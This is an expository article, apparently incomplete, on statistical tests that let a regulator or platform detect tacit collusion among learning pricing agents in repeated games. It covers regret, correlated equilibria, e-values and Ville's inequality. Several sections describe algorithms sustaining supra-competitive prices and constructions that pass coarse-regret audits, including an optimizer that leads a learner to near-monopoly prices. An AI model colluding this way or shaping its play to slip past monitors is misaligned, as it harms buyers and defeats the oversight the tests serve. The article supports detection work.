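# Testing from observed play whether learning agents in repeated games follow an equilibrium or have begun to collude

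## The monitor's problem and the statistical tools it needs

A repeated game is a strategic situation that the same players face repeatedly, such as rival shops repricing every morning or power stations bidding each day into the same electricity auction. Programs now make many of these choices, and some are learning agents, which adjust their choices based on past payoffs. Researchers have found that such programs can settle on prices above the competitive level without being instructed to and without communicating. A monitor, which may be a regulator, the platform that hosts the market or another agent, sees the rounds one at a time and wants to know early whether play still fits a stated equilibrium.

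Economists call play tacit collusion when it keeps payoffs above the competitive level without any communicated agreement. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, quote the US Supreme Court's 1993 description of it as a process "not in itself unlawful", and they review the evidence that algorithms can arrive at it. In a simulation by Calvano and colleagues, sellers running a common reinforcement-learning method, instructed only to maximise their own profit, learned to sustain high prices. In German petrol retailing, prices rose substantially after both firms in a two-firm market had switched to algorithmic pricing. Some researchers dispute that the simulations show collusion, and Abada and Lambin showed that similar outcomes can come from imperfect exploration, in which programs try too few alternatives. A monitor working from observed play does not need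 to settle this dispute, because the sellers forgo the same payoffs under either explanation.

### A pricing game

Two sellers each post a price, Low or High, in every round. The table gives their payoffs, with Seller 1's first.

| | Seller 2 posts Low | Seller 2 posts High |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 posts Low | 0.3, 0.3 | 1.0, 0 |
| Seller 1 posts High | 0, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

A single round of this is the stage game. If Seller 2 posts High, Seller 1 earns 0.6 by matching and 1.0 by undercutting. If Seller 2 posts Low, Seller 1 earns 0.3 with Low and nothing with High. Low earns more either way, and the game is symmetric, so the only stage-game equilibrium is for both sellers to post Low. Each would earn twice as much if both posted High. High is a supra-competitive price, meaning a price above the one in the stage game's equilibrium.

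When both sellers post High, each forgoes 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 a round by not undercutting. The gap, written η, is the average payoff forgone per round. If both post High in half of the rounds and both post Low in the other half, the gap is 0.2. A seller may have good reason not to undercut, since doing so can lead to a price war later, and among patient players that threat can make collusion an equilibrium of the repeated game.

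Hartline and colleagues work out a less stylised case. Two sellers with unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2 face buyers whose valuations of each good are uniform between 0 and 1. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but the sellers earn more in total at about 0.60 and 0.66. These collusive prices are only a fifth above the equilibrium prices, and a monitor that did not know the costs could easily mistake them for competitive prices.

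### Equilibrium and regret

Let player *i* choose an action $a_i$, let $a_{-i}$ stand for the actions of everyone else, and scale the payoffs $u_i$ to lie between 0 and 1. Let π be the joint distribution from which the actions come. Then π is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every fixed alternative $a_i'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})].$$

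This condition means that no player would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to choose independently of one another. A correlated equilibrium allows their choices to be dependent, but the inequality must hold conditional on $a_i$, for every action that player *i* sometimes takes. For example, two drivers who obey a traffic light do not choose independently, but each does best to go on green and stop on red. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

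In the pricing game, all three concepts require both sellers to always post Low. A seller that switched to Low throughout would gain 0.4 in each round where both post High and 0.3 in each round where it alone posts High, and it would lose nothing in the others. So if a seller posts High with any positive probability, play violates even the coarse condition, the weakest of the three.

Learning agents will violate a condition this strict, because they must try an action to find out what it earns. Suppose each seller posts High in a tenth of the rounds, at random and independently of the other. Each then forgoes 0.1 × (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.031 a round. A monitor that treats this much experimentation as harmless sets a tolerance ε of at least 0.031 and accepts any play in which the right-hand side of the inequality exceeds the left by no more than ε.

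Regret measures the same thing on a record of actual play. After *T* rounds, player *i*'s regret is

$$\max_{a_i'}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i,t})-u_i(a_{i,t},a_{-i,t})\big],$$

or how much more the player would have earned in total with the best fixed action, the others' play held as it was. The first term in the brackets is a counterfactual payoff, what the player would have earned in that round with an action it did not take. Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, allows a finer comparison: it replaces each action the player used with the best substitute for that particular action.

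A seller's regret against the best fixed price can be negative while its calibrated regret is positive. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that calibrated regret measures how much better off a seller could be by using the information that its own pricing decisions reveal. Take a single seller with three prices whose market alternates between busy and quiet days. On busy days the prices 1, 2 and 3 earn 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8; on quiet days they earn 0.3, 0 and 0. The seller charges 2 on busy days and 1 on quiet ones, earning 0.9 over each pair of days. The best fixed price, 3, would have earned 0.8, so the seller's regret against it is negative. But the seller would have earned 0.2 more per pair by charging 3 every time it charged 2, so its calibrated regret is positive.

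Dividing a player's regret by *T* gives the largest amount by which the recorded frequencies of play violate that player's coarse inequality. So if every agent's average regret shrinks to zero, the record of play converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and if average calibrated regret shrinks to zero, it converges to the set of correlated equilibria. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) restates this well-known result. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* (2021) notes that in two-player zero-sum games, vanishing ordinary regret is enough for average play to reach a Nash equilibrium. Equilibrium is a reasonable benchmark for learning agents because competent learners should reach it, at least on average over time. Two sellers that have both played High for 1,000 rounds each have a regret of 400, and no program whose average regret vanishes could keep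 playing that way.

### What the monitor can see

Computing the 400 figure requires the posted prices and the payoff table, and monitors often lack one or the other. The seller's own program typically observes sales only at the price it posted, so even the seller does not know what it would have earned at other prices. An outsider may not know the seller's costs either.

Published tests differ in the data they need. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives two tests. The first uses the payoff of every alternative action in every round but needs no knowledge of the strategies behind the play. The second is for a monitor that knows the prescribed strategy but cannot observe payoffs. An earlier fixed-sample test by Babichenko and colleagues required both the payoffs and the prescribed strategy. In *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine,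 Scheid and colleagues, 2026), the players have agreed on a probability for each action. They see only the actions played, which they compare with the agreed probabilities. The auditor in Hartline, Wang and Zhang's work uses a log of posted prices, the demand at those prices and the distribution from which the pricing program drew each price. It knows only a range for the seller's cost.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

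In each case the monitor starts from a null hypothesis, a statement about play that it assumes until it has enough evidence to reject it. One example is that neither seller would gain by deviating. An ordinary test fixes the number of rounds in advance, computes a p-value at the end, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 5%. At that level, the test rejects a true null hypothesis at most one time in twenty.

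A monitor has no natural end point, and the obvious shortcut is to compute the p-value after every round and act the first time it dips below 5%. Every look is then a fresh chance to be wrong. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the damage for trials that compare two equally good treatments at regular intervals:

| Looks at the data, each at the 5% level | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
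|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false rejection | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% | 53% |

The chance of a false alarm grows slowly because successive looks share most of their data, but it reaches 100% if the sample can grow without limit, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out for online experiments. The standardised average behind the p-value keeps fluctuating and will eventually cross any fixed threshold. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, use an old name for this practice, "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Gauthier and colleagues raise the same objection to re-running a fixed-sample equilibrium test on a growing record of play.

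In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated survey answers with no real effect and tested after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The ordinary test found a spurious effect at some point in about 35% of 1,000 runs. The test they propose, which belongs to the family described below, did so in under 5%.

Pocock's own remedy was to use a stricter significance level at each look, about 1% for ten looks. It works, but the analyst has to decide in advance how many looks there will be. That suits a clinical trial with a planned number of patients, but not a market, which has no last round.

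### Testing by betting

Abraham Wald developed another method, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. Ramdas and Wang illustrate it with a coin. The null hypothesis is that heads has a probability of 0.5, and the alternative is that it has a probability of 0.6. The analyst keeps a score that starts at 1. After each toss, the analyst multiplies the score by the probability of the result under the alternative divided by its probability under the null, which is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for heads and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for tails. The analyst rejects the null if the score reaches 20, stops without rejecting it if the score falls to 0.05, and otherwise tosses again.

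The best fixed-sample test with error rates of 5% on both sides needs 280 tosses. In 10,000 simulated runs, Wald's test, which checks the score after every toss, needed about half as many, averaging 137.7 when the coin was fair and 139.3 when it was biased, with slightly lower error rates. Checking after every toss is safe because, if the coin is fair, the factor applied to the score in each round averages 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.

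An e-value is a nonnegative statistic *E* whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. It can be read as the amount a gambler gets back after staking 1 unit against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet is fair or worse for the gambler, so a large return is unlikely. By Markov's inequality, the chance that *E* reaches *b* is at most 1/*b*.

Now let the gambler reinvest. Starting with 1 unit, it puts its money at risk in round after round, and its wealth after *t* rounds is the product

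$$W_t = E_1 \times E_2 \times \cdots \times E_t .$$

This is the wealth process. The gambler may choose each bet in the light of everything seen so far, provided it fixes the bet before the round takes place and the bet is still no better than fair given that history. The size of each bet depends on the betting fraction λ, the share of wealth staked against the null hypothesis in each round; in the equilibrium tests, a bet pays when the player would have done better with another action. Under the null hypothesis the expected wealth after the next round is then at most the present wealth:

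$$\mathbb{E}[W_t \mid \text{rounds } 1,\dots,t-1] \;\le\; W_{t-1}.$$

Probabilists call a process with this property a supermartingale. The property can hold even when the rounds are not independent, which will matter when the players learn.

### Ville's inequality

Markov's inequality covers wealth at one time fixed in advance. The monitor wants to know how likely the gambler is to look rich at any time whatever. The French mathematician Jean Ville answered this in 1939: if the null hypothesis is true,

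$$\Pr\big(W_t \ge b \ \text{ for some } t\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{b}.$$

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops betting the first time its wealth reaches *b*, or at round *T* if that comes sooner. Choosing when to stop cannot make unfavourable bets favourable, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. The gambler finishes with at least *b* if its wealth reached *b* by round *T*, and with at least zero otherwise, so the expected final wealth is at least *b* times the probability of reaching *b* by round *T*. That product is therefore at most 1. Dividing by *b* and letting *T* grow without limit shows that the probability of ever reaching *b* is at most 1/*b*.

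The monitor therefore sets the threshold *b* at 1/α, where α is the error rate it can accept, and raises an alarm the first time wealth reaches *b*. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. The monitor may check wealth after every round, indefinitely, and may change its mind about when to stop.

The test is slightly stricter than it needs to be. Wealth moves in jumps and usually lands above 20 rather than exactly on it, so the true error rate is below 5%, though *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the inequality as "quite tight" in practice. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to close some of this gap with a threshold lower than 1/α. A monitor that commits to a last round *N* can use such a threshold, but it may lose the guarantee if it continues past *N*. Using the betting form does not rule out better tests, because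 Ramdas and Wang prove that every sequential test with error rate α is equivalent to applying the threshold 1/α to some e-process. An e-process is a slight generalisation of the wealth process whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops.

They also show that a second investigator may continue the first one's test. If the wealth in a platform's test stands at 6 when it refers a case to a regulator, the regulator can design new bets, start from 6 and keep the same threshold.

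### Measuring how good a test is

The false alarm (Type I error) rate is the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. In the scheme of Capitaine and colleagues, the players respond to an alarm by punishing each other permanently, so a false alarm ends cooperation that nobody had broken. In a pricing audit, a false alarm means failing a competitive seller. Ville's inequality bounds the false alarm rate regardless of which deviation the monitor is designed to detect.

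Power is the probability that a test raises an alarm when a particular deviation is present. Missing the deviation is a Type II error. In the coin example, Wald's test had a power of 0.96 against the bias it was built for. Against a smaller bias of 0.55, its power was 0.52, and it took 234.5 tosses on average to reach a decision.

Wald's test can miss a deviation because it stops if wealth falls to 0.05. A monitor that never stops before an alarm will eventually detect any deviation that makes its wealth grow steadily, so detection time, the number of rounds from the start of the deviation to the alarm, is a more informative measure for an open-ended test. It is roughly the logarithm of the alarm threshold divided by the average growth of log wealth per round. For the 0.6 coin, the growth is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020, and ln 20 / 0.020 gives about 150 tosses, close to the simulated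 average.

The same sum for the 0.55 coin comes out slightly below zero. The gambler is betting on the right side but stakes as if the bias were twice as large, so the losses on tails slightly outweigh the gains on heads. Whether and when the alarm comes is then a matter of luck. The false alarm guarantee holds for any stake that keeps the bets no better than fair under the null hypothesis, but detection time depends heavily on how well the stake is chosen.

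## Choosing the hypothesis to test

A monitor cannot test whether "the agents play an equilibrium" until it specifies which game the equilibrium belongs to. Two sellers who meet in the pricing game every morning play a one-round game many times, but also a single long game made up of all the rounds. The only equilibrium of the one-round game is for both to post Low. The long game has a vast number of equilibria, including some in which both sellers post High in every round.

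### Equilibria of the repeated game

Suppose both sellers follow this plan: post High until somebody posts Low, and from then on post Low for ever. Let the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. A seller that keeps to the plan earns 0.6 in every round, worth 0.6/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that undercuts earns 1.0 once and 0.3 in every later round. Keeping to the plan is at least as good if

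$$\frac{0.6}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;1.0+\frac{0.3\,\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{4}{7}\approx 0.57 .$$

The threat is credible because once both sellers post Low, neither gains by returning to High alone. A milder threat can also work. If the sellers answer undercutting with two rounds of Low and then return to High, the undercutter gains 0.4 at once and loses 0.3 in each of the next two rounds. This deters undercutting if δ + δ² is at least 4/3, which requires a δ of at least about 0.76. Most firms are far more patient than this. For example, a firm that reprices daily and discounts the future at 10% a year has a δ of about 0.9997.

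The folk theorem generalises the example. Any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself can arise in some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, if the players are patient enough. In the pricing game, a seller can guarantee itself 0.3 by posting Low, so any feasible pair of averages that are both above 0.3 qualifies. For instance, the sellers could take turns undercutting each other and average 0.5 each.

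The monitor is even worse off with a finite record of this game, because no such record lets it reject "some equilibrium of the repeated game" if it does not know how patient the sellers are. For example, Seller 1 might post High and Seller 2 Low for 1,000 rounds, so that Seller 1 earns nothing. This too can be the start of an equilibrium, in which both sellers post High from round 1,001 onwards and any earlier departure leads to Low for ever. Seller 1 will accept the 1,000 rounds without earnings if δ¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.6 is at least 0.3, which means δ must be at least 0.9993. The firm that reprices daily is patient enough.

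This would change if the sellers knew which round was last. Both would post Low in that round whatever had happened before, so neither could threaten to punish a Low price in the round before it. They would therefore post Low in that round too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. Hartline and colleagues cite a folk theorem for finitely repeated games, but the pricing game does not meet its conditions because it has only one stage-game equilibrium. In games that do meet them, collusive equilibria can exist even with a fixed horizon. Hartline and colleagues conclude that a regulator should treat equilibria that rest on punishing past actions as collusive, and should judge sellers by the stage game.

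### The usable null hypotheses

The table lists six null hypotheses that refer to the stage game. The first four run from narrow to wide.

| Null hypothesis | Play it permits | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|
| One specified strategy | Actions drawn with the stated probabilities | Play differs from the stated strategy, for better or worse |
| Some stage-game Nash equilibrium | Independent choices from which nobody gains by deviating | Some player could gain, or the choices are not independent |
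| Correlated equilibrium | Choices that depend on shared information, if each is a best response whenever a player makes it | Some player had a better substitute for one of its actions |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Any joint play that no fixed action would beat | Some player would have earned more with one fixed action throughout |
| Any of the last three, up to a tolerance ε | The same play, plus deviations worth up to ε a round | Some player forwent more than ε a round |
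| Low calibrated regret for one seller | Anything at all from the other sellers | That seller could have earned appreciably more by substituting for its own prices |

A specified strategy gives the monitor the sharpest test, but a rejection may have nothing to do with collusion. If the stated strategy is to post High in a tenth of the rounds as an experiment, a seller that stops experimenting and always posts Low violates it by becoming more competitive. The stated strategy may even be the cooperative one, as in the scheme of Capitaine and colleagues, where the players have agreed on it and a rejection indicates that one of them has stopped cooperating.

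A monitor can test whether players are at some stage-game Nash equilibrium without knowing which one. Gauthier and colleagues use this null hypothesis in their main test and assume that players draw their actions each round from one fixed distribution, which learning agents do not do. Their null uses the same payoff inequalities as a coarse correlated equilibrium. These inequalities compare each player's payoff with what it would get from any fixed action. This comparison is enough if sellers set prices independently, as a Nash equilibrium requires, because a seller's own price then carries no information about its rival's. But the inequalities do not check for independence, so a test based on them will rarely raise an alarm if sellers coordinate their prices in a way that satisfies them.

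A correlated equilibrium lets choices depend on each other, and Hartline and colleagues argue that any reasonable definition of competition must allow this. For example, hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week. If they all charge more on Tuesdays, their prices move together without any collusion.

The test needs a tolerance. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the alternative hypothesis cannot simply be "not an equilibrium", because the gap could then be too small for any test to find reliably. They look only for gaps of at least some positive η. But a tolerance set too high can pass sellers whose prices are above the best equilibrium. In their 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers running Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method, in the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and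 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the best equilibrium. Yet their regret was only between 0.001 and 0.01 per round, because near the best price a seller loses little by charging somewhat too much. A tolerance of 0.031, which allowed for harmless experimentation in the two-price game, would pass these sellers.

Low calibrated regret is the correlated-equilibrium condition applied to one seller's record. It restricts that seller more than the coarse condition does but places no restriction on the others, so neither condition implies the other. Hartline and colleagues favour it partly because a seller can comply whatever its rivals do. Known learning algorithms guarantee that average calibrated regret shrinks to zero against any opponent.

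This null hypothesis concerns the record of play, not the program behind it. Suppose a seller secretly tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and ends up running the competitive one. The test by Hartline and colleagues would pass this seller. They prove that no test of the data could reliably fail the seller, because the data contain no information about the collusive program, which never ran.

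### Sellers who make mistakes

Each of these nulls can fail because a seller is incompetent. Suppose Seller 2 always posts Low and Seller 1, through a programming error, posts High half the time. Seller 1 then earns 0.15 a round when it could earn 0.3. This gap of 0.15 is well above any sensible tolerance, so the monitor rejects the null, even though Seller 1 is hurting only itself.

Here the payoffs show that Seller 1 is not profiting, but they are less helpful when both sellers err. If each posts High at random in half the rounds, each forgoes 0.175 a round but still earns 0.475, well above the competitive 0.3. Two sellers who had settled on a partly collusive scheme would look the same to a monitor that checks only average payoffs. Telling error from collusion takes evidence beyond the rejection itself.

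Hartline and colleagues accept that their audit fails sellers who do not optimise. They consider this a minor drawback because firms adopt pricing algorithms to make money and good ones are easy to find, so a firm has no business reason to use one that does not optimise. The argument is reasonable for a rule about which programs sellers may use, but it does not make a failed audit evidence of an understanding between the sellers.

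### High prices without regret

The opposite failure, in which prices well above the competitive level satisfy the null, is more troubling for a monitor. It can happen when agents have more than two prices to choose from, but not in the two-price game, where even the coarse condition rules out High.

Take two sellers with no costs and one buyer per round, who will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper seller, or from either with equal chance if they tie. Economists call this Bertrand competition. In equilibrium the price is close to zero, since each seller wants to undercut the other. Now let a shared random draw set a single price *x* in each round, which both sellers post, with

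$$\Pr[x\ge p]=\frac{1}{e\,p}\quad\text{for } p \text{ between } 1/e \text{ and } 1,$$

where 1/*e* is about 0.37. The sellers then charge the full price of 1 in 37% of rounds. The average price is 2/*e*, about 0.74, and each seller earns half of that, 0.37.

A seller that switched to one fixed price *p* would do no better. It would win the buyer only in rounds where the common price is above *p*, which happens with probability 0.37/*p*, so it would earn *p* × 0.37/*p* = 0.37, the same as it earns already. Each seller's regret is therefore zero, and play is a coarse correlated equilibrium at nearly three-quarters of the monopoly price. Each seller's calibrated regret is large, though, because shaving a little off every price it posted would have won it every buyer and roughly doubled its income.

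The example adapts a construction by Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*. They prove that for any demand function that never rises with price, some coarse correlated equilibrium gives each of two sellers at least 1/(4*e*²), or about 3%, of the monopoly profit. When they computed the best such equilibrium for several standard demand functions, each seller received roughly 1/*e* of the monopoly profit. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by searching for the coarse correlated equilibria furthest from the Nash equilibria of Bertrand games. When the cheaper seller takes the whole market, the convergence of regret-minimising sellers to some coarse correlated equilibrium does not ensure competitive prices.

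The problem also arises under logit demand, where the cheaper seller gets a larger share of the buyers but not all of them. If every buyer must buy from one of the two sellers, the equilibrium price is the unit cost plus 2/μ, where μ measures how sensitive buyers are to price. Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that some pairs of regret-minimising sellers nonetheless reach arbitrarily high prices.

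Coarse correlated equilibrium can be less of a problem as a null hypothesis when firms compete by choosing quantities, as in the Cournot model. *No-regret Learning in Cournot Games* (2019) calls this equilibrium a "loose notion" that can include plainly suboptimal actions. But Nadav and Piliouras showed in 2010 that regret-minimising firms approach the Nash equilibrium when prices fall linearly with total output and costs are convex. Whether coarse correlated equilibrium is an adequate null therefore depends on the market.

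The number of sellers also matters. Maiti and colleagues find that the profit available in coarse correlated equilibria of Bertrand games falls exponentially as sellers are added and becomes negligible with more than five. A weak null hypothesis is therefore riskiest in a two-firm market, where these equilibria allow the most profit.

The stricter correlated-equilibrium null rules out the high prices. Maiti and colleagues prove that in a Bertrand game with two sellers and equal costs, no correlated equilibrium gives a seller more than one price step of profit per unit of demand, which is one cent if prices move in cents. A seller that posts a price well above cost would do better with some lower price whenever its rival is likely to match or undercut it. This result requires both sellers to have no calibrated regret. Maiti and colleagues also construct a case in which one seller has no calibrated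 regret, the other has no ordinary regret, and high prices persist. With three or more sellers, prices come down if at least two have no calibrated regret.

All these results concern what a null permits, not what learning programs usually do. Maiti and colleagues stress that a high-price equilibrium can exist without any particular learner reaching it. When Nisan and Zerah ran each of two textbook regret-minimising algorithms against copies of itself, prices fell to the competitive level. They trace this to a property they call domination avoidance, meaning that the learner almost never takes an action that has done worse than a single alternative in nearly every past round. When all sellers have this property, prices in Nisan and Zerah's logit market provably end up within two price steps of equilibrium. Learners that minimise calibrated regret have the property, as do mean-based learners,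 which seldom choose an action whose average past payoff is clearly below that of another.

A Q-learner values an action by its immediate payoff plus the payoffs it expects afterwards. It can therefore learn that undercutting today brings a price war tomorrow, and decline to undercut even when undercutting has given a higher immediate payoff in every round. The folk theorem relies on the same mechanism, in which the threat of future punishment can sustain collusion.

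### A seller that knows more than the monitor

The coarse null has another gap when a seller has private information. Hartline and colleagues return to their two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, whose equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1 can now tell when a buyer values both goods at 0.5 or less, which is true of a quarter of buyers. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while Seller 2 charges every buyer 0.66.

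Seller 1 earns about 0.020 a round from the low-value buyers and 0.158 from the rest, for a total of 0.178. Its best single price against a rival charging 0.66 is about 0.52, which would have earned 0.177, so it just barely has no regret. Its earnings from its private information cover what it forgoes by not competing for the other buyers.

Calibrated regret distinguishes the two. If Seller 1 had posted 0.60 each time it posted 0.66, it would have earned 0.013 more a round, and with 0.52 it would have earned 0.019 more. Its price of 0.30 was already the best one for the low-value buyers. A monitor does not need to know what Seller 1 knows about its buyers, because that information leads Seller 1 to post a second price, and the monitor can judge each price separately.

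Hartline and colleagues claim the absence of ordinary regret for Seller 1 but not for Seller 2, because Seller 2 earns about 0.130 a round and would have earned 0.138 by posting a price of 0.57. A monitor that applied even the coarse null to both sellers could in principle detect the arrangement through Seller 2, provided its tolerance was below 0.008.

### Leading a learner to high prices

In their 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues remove both the private information and Seller 2's regret. The sellers have no costs, and each chooses a price of 1, 2 or 3. The table gives their payoffs per round, with Seller 1's first and not scaled to lie below 1.

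| | Seller 2 posts 1 | Seller 2 posts 2 | Seller 2 posts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 posts 1 | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.850, 0.300 | 0.872, 0.385 |
| Seller 1 posts 2 | 0.770, 0.615 | 1.230, 0.770 | 1.700, 0.450 |
| Seller 1 posts 3 | 0.615, 0.795 | 1.155, 1.230 | 1.845, 1.155 |

In the best equilibrium, both sellers post a price of 2. Seller 2 runs a mean-based learner. Seller 1 posts a price of 1 for 1,000 rounds and then 3 for 1,100 rounds.

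During the first stretch, Seller 2 posts price 1 because it looks slightly better than price 3. When Seller 1 raises its price to 3, price 3 starts to earn Seller 2 much more than price 1 and soon has the highest total. Price 2 would now earn even more per round (1.230 against 1.155), but its total fell 85 behind price 3's during the first stretch. It makes up only 0.075 a round, so it needs 1,133 rounds to catch up, and Seller 1 stops just before then.

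If we ignore the short delay while Seller 2 adjusts, Seller 1 earns 2,644.5 in total and Seller 2 earns 1,655.5, compared with 2,583 and 1,617 in equilibrium. Neither seller has ordinary regret, because the best fixed price for each is 3, and always posting it would have earned that seller the same total. Both have calibrated regret, because Seller 1 would have gained 155 by posting 2 whenever it posted 1, and Seller 2 would have gained 82.5 by posting 2 whenever it posted 3.

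Over the whole record, the harm to buyers is modest: they pay 2.05 on average, compared with 2 in equilibrium. The regret vanishes only at the end. After the first 1,000 rounds, Seller 1 has earned 155 less than it would have with a fixed price of 2, so a monitor that tests during play might well reject the coarse null at that point and flag Seller 1 while its prices were below the competitive level.

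*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) considers two sellers. One, the learner, behaves reasonably, running an algorithm that guarantees no regret, or even no calibrated regret. The other, the optimizer, draws its price from the same distribution in every round and ignores everything the learner does. In the Bertrand game, a uniform draw between 0 and 1 is enough to raise prices. The learner's best reply is to price at about 0.5, which earns it 0.25 on average, while the optimizer earns 0.125. Buyers therefore pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would bring the price close to zero.

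The optimizer can do better by choosing its price distribution well. In the paper's calculations with 100 price levels, each seller then earns about 0.36 and the average price is about 0.73. Nearly every price from 0.36 to 0.98 is an equally good reply for the learner, and a slight adjustment to the distribution makes the learner settle on 0.98.

The learner has no regret of either kind. The optimizer has a great deal of both, because a fixed price of 0.97 would have earned 0.97 against a rival that always posts 0.98. The optimizer still has no reason to switch to 0.97. Regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed, but a real switch would lead the learner to undercut the new price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the learner has no calibrated regret and the optimizer uses its best fixed distribution, neither could gain appreciably by using any other algorithm, so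 the two algorithms are in equilibrium even though the optimizer's prices are not.

### Whether such outcomes are collusion

Many economists would not call the two constructions collusion. Calvano and colleagues, following Joseph Harrington, reserve that word for schemes of reward and punishment that make it worthwhile to keep prices high, and they attribute other high prices to a failure to optimise. On that view, the two constructions are curiosities, and a test whose null hypothesis excludes them flags too much.

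Arunachaleswaran and colleagues reply that their sellers fit neither category. The optimizer never reacts, so it cannot make threats, and each program is a best response to the other. If near-monopoly prices can arise this way, they argue, the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without threats. Their argument depends heavily on what counts as optimizing, because the optimizer's program was a good choice given how the learner would respond, even though its prices were poor responses to those the learner actually posted.

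Hartline and colleagues care less about what causes high prices than about whether a rule can exclude them. They argue that auditing every seller for calibrated regret would catch the optimizer, because two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret while posting supra-competitive prices. This is a good reason for a monitor to prefer calibrated regret and to test every seller. But the audit does not settle whether the optimizer has done anything wrong, and the learner passes even though it also profits from the high prices.

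Hartline and colleagues' standard, low calibrated regret, also requires sellers, roughly, to ignore how their rivals will respond to their prices. Policy regret, a different measure, compares what a player earned with what it would have earned under another policy once the others had responded to it. Two patient sellers who sustain High by threats have no policy regret, since undercutting would soon lose them more than it gained, though each has an ordinary regret of 0.4 a round. Hartline and colleagues therefore regard algorithms that minimise policy regret as problematic. In a 1988 case that they cite, Judge Breyer doubted that a court could devise a workable order telling a firm to ignore its rivals' probable responses when it sets prices. Algorithms can comply with such a rule more easily than human managers could, because a firm can choose a program that responds only to what each price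 would have earned against the prices its rivals actually posted.

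## Testing play against a known strategy

A monitor that knows how likely each player should be to choose each action can compare observed play with those probabilities without knowing anyone's payoffs or costs. The probabilities may come from an agreement between the players, as in Capitaine and colleagues' scheme, or from a computed equilibrium. Gauthier and colleagues also suggest taking them from risk policies in automated trading or coordination rules for self-driving cars. The test works like Wald's coin test, with a player's actions in place of the tosses.

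### The likelihood ratio as a bet

Let $\pi_i(a)$ be the probability that the stated strategy gives to player *i*'s action *a*. The monitor also picks an alternative strategy $\pi_i^{(1)}$, which is its guess at how the player might deviate. After round *t*, it multiplies its wealth by the likelihood ratio of the action $a_t$ that it saw player *i* take:

$$E_t=\frac{\pi_i^{(1)}(a_t)}{\pi_i(a_t)}.$$

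If the player follows the stated strategy, the expected value of this factor is

$$\sum_a \pi_i(a)\,\frac{\pi_i^{(1)}(a)}{\pi_i(a)}=\sum_a \pi_i^{(1)}(a)=1.$$

The ratio is therefore an e-value whatever alternative the monitor picks, and the running product is a wealth process.

The monitor keeps a separate wealth process for each of the *n* players. Under the null hypothesis, Ville's inequality bounds each process's chance of ever reaching *b* by 1/*b*, so the chance that any of them does is at most *n*/*b*. Setting *b* = *n*/α therefore keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below α. For two players and a rate of 5%, the threshold is 40.

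Testing each player separately cannot detect coordination between players who each keep to the stated probabilities. Suppose two players should each choose between two actions by tossing their own coin, but they secretly share one. Each still plays 50/50, so neither wealth process tends to grow. The monitor can instead treat the pair of actions as a single action and bet that the two choices match more than half the time. The same calculation shows that the resulting ratio is an e-value.

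### How long detection takes

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how easily data can distinguish two strategies:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i^{(1)}\,\|\,\pi_i)=\sum_a \pi_i^{(1)}(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_i^{(1)}(a)}{\pi_i(a)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the alternative strategy from the null strategy is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. It is also the average growth of log wealth per round when the player follows the alternative. Saha and Ramdas (2024) note in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* that no other way of betting against the null makes wealth grow faster in that case, a result that goes back to work by Kelly and Breiman in the 1950s and 1960s.

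The overshoot constant *C* is the largest absolute value of the log ratio over the actions that the alternative uses. It limits how far log wealth can move in one round. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the average detection time τ satisfies

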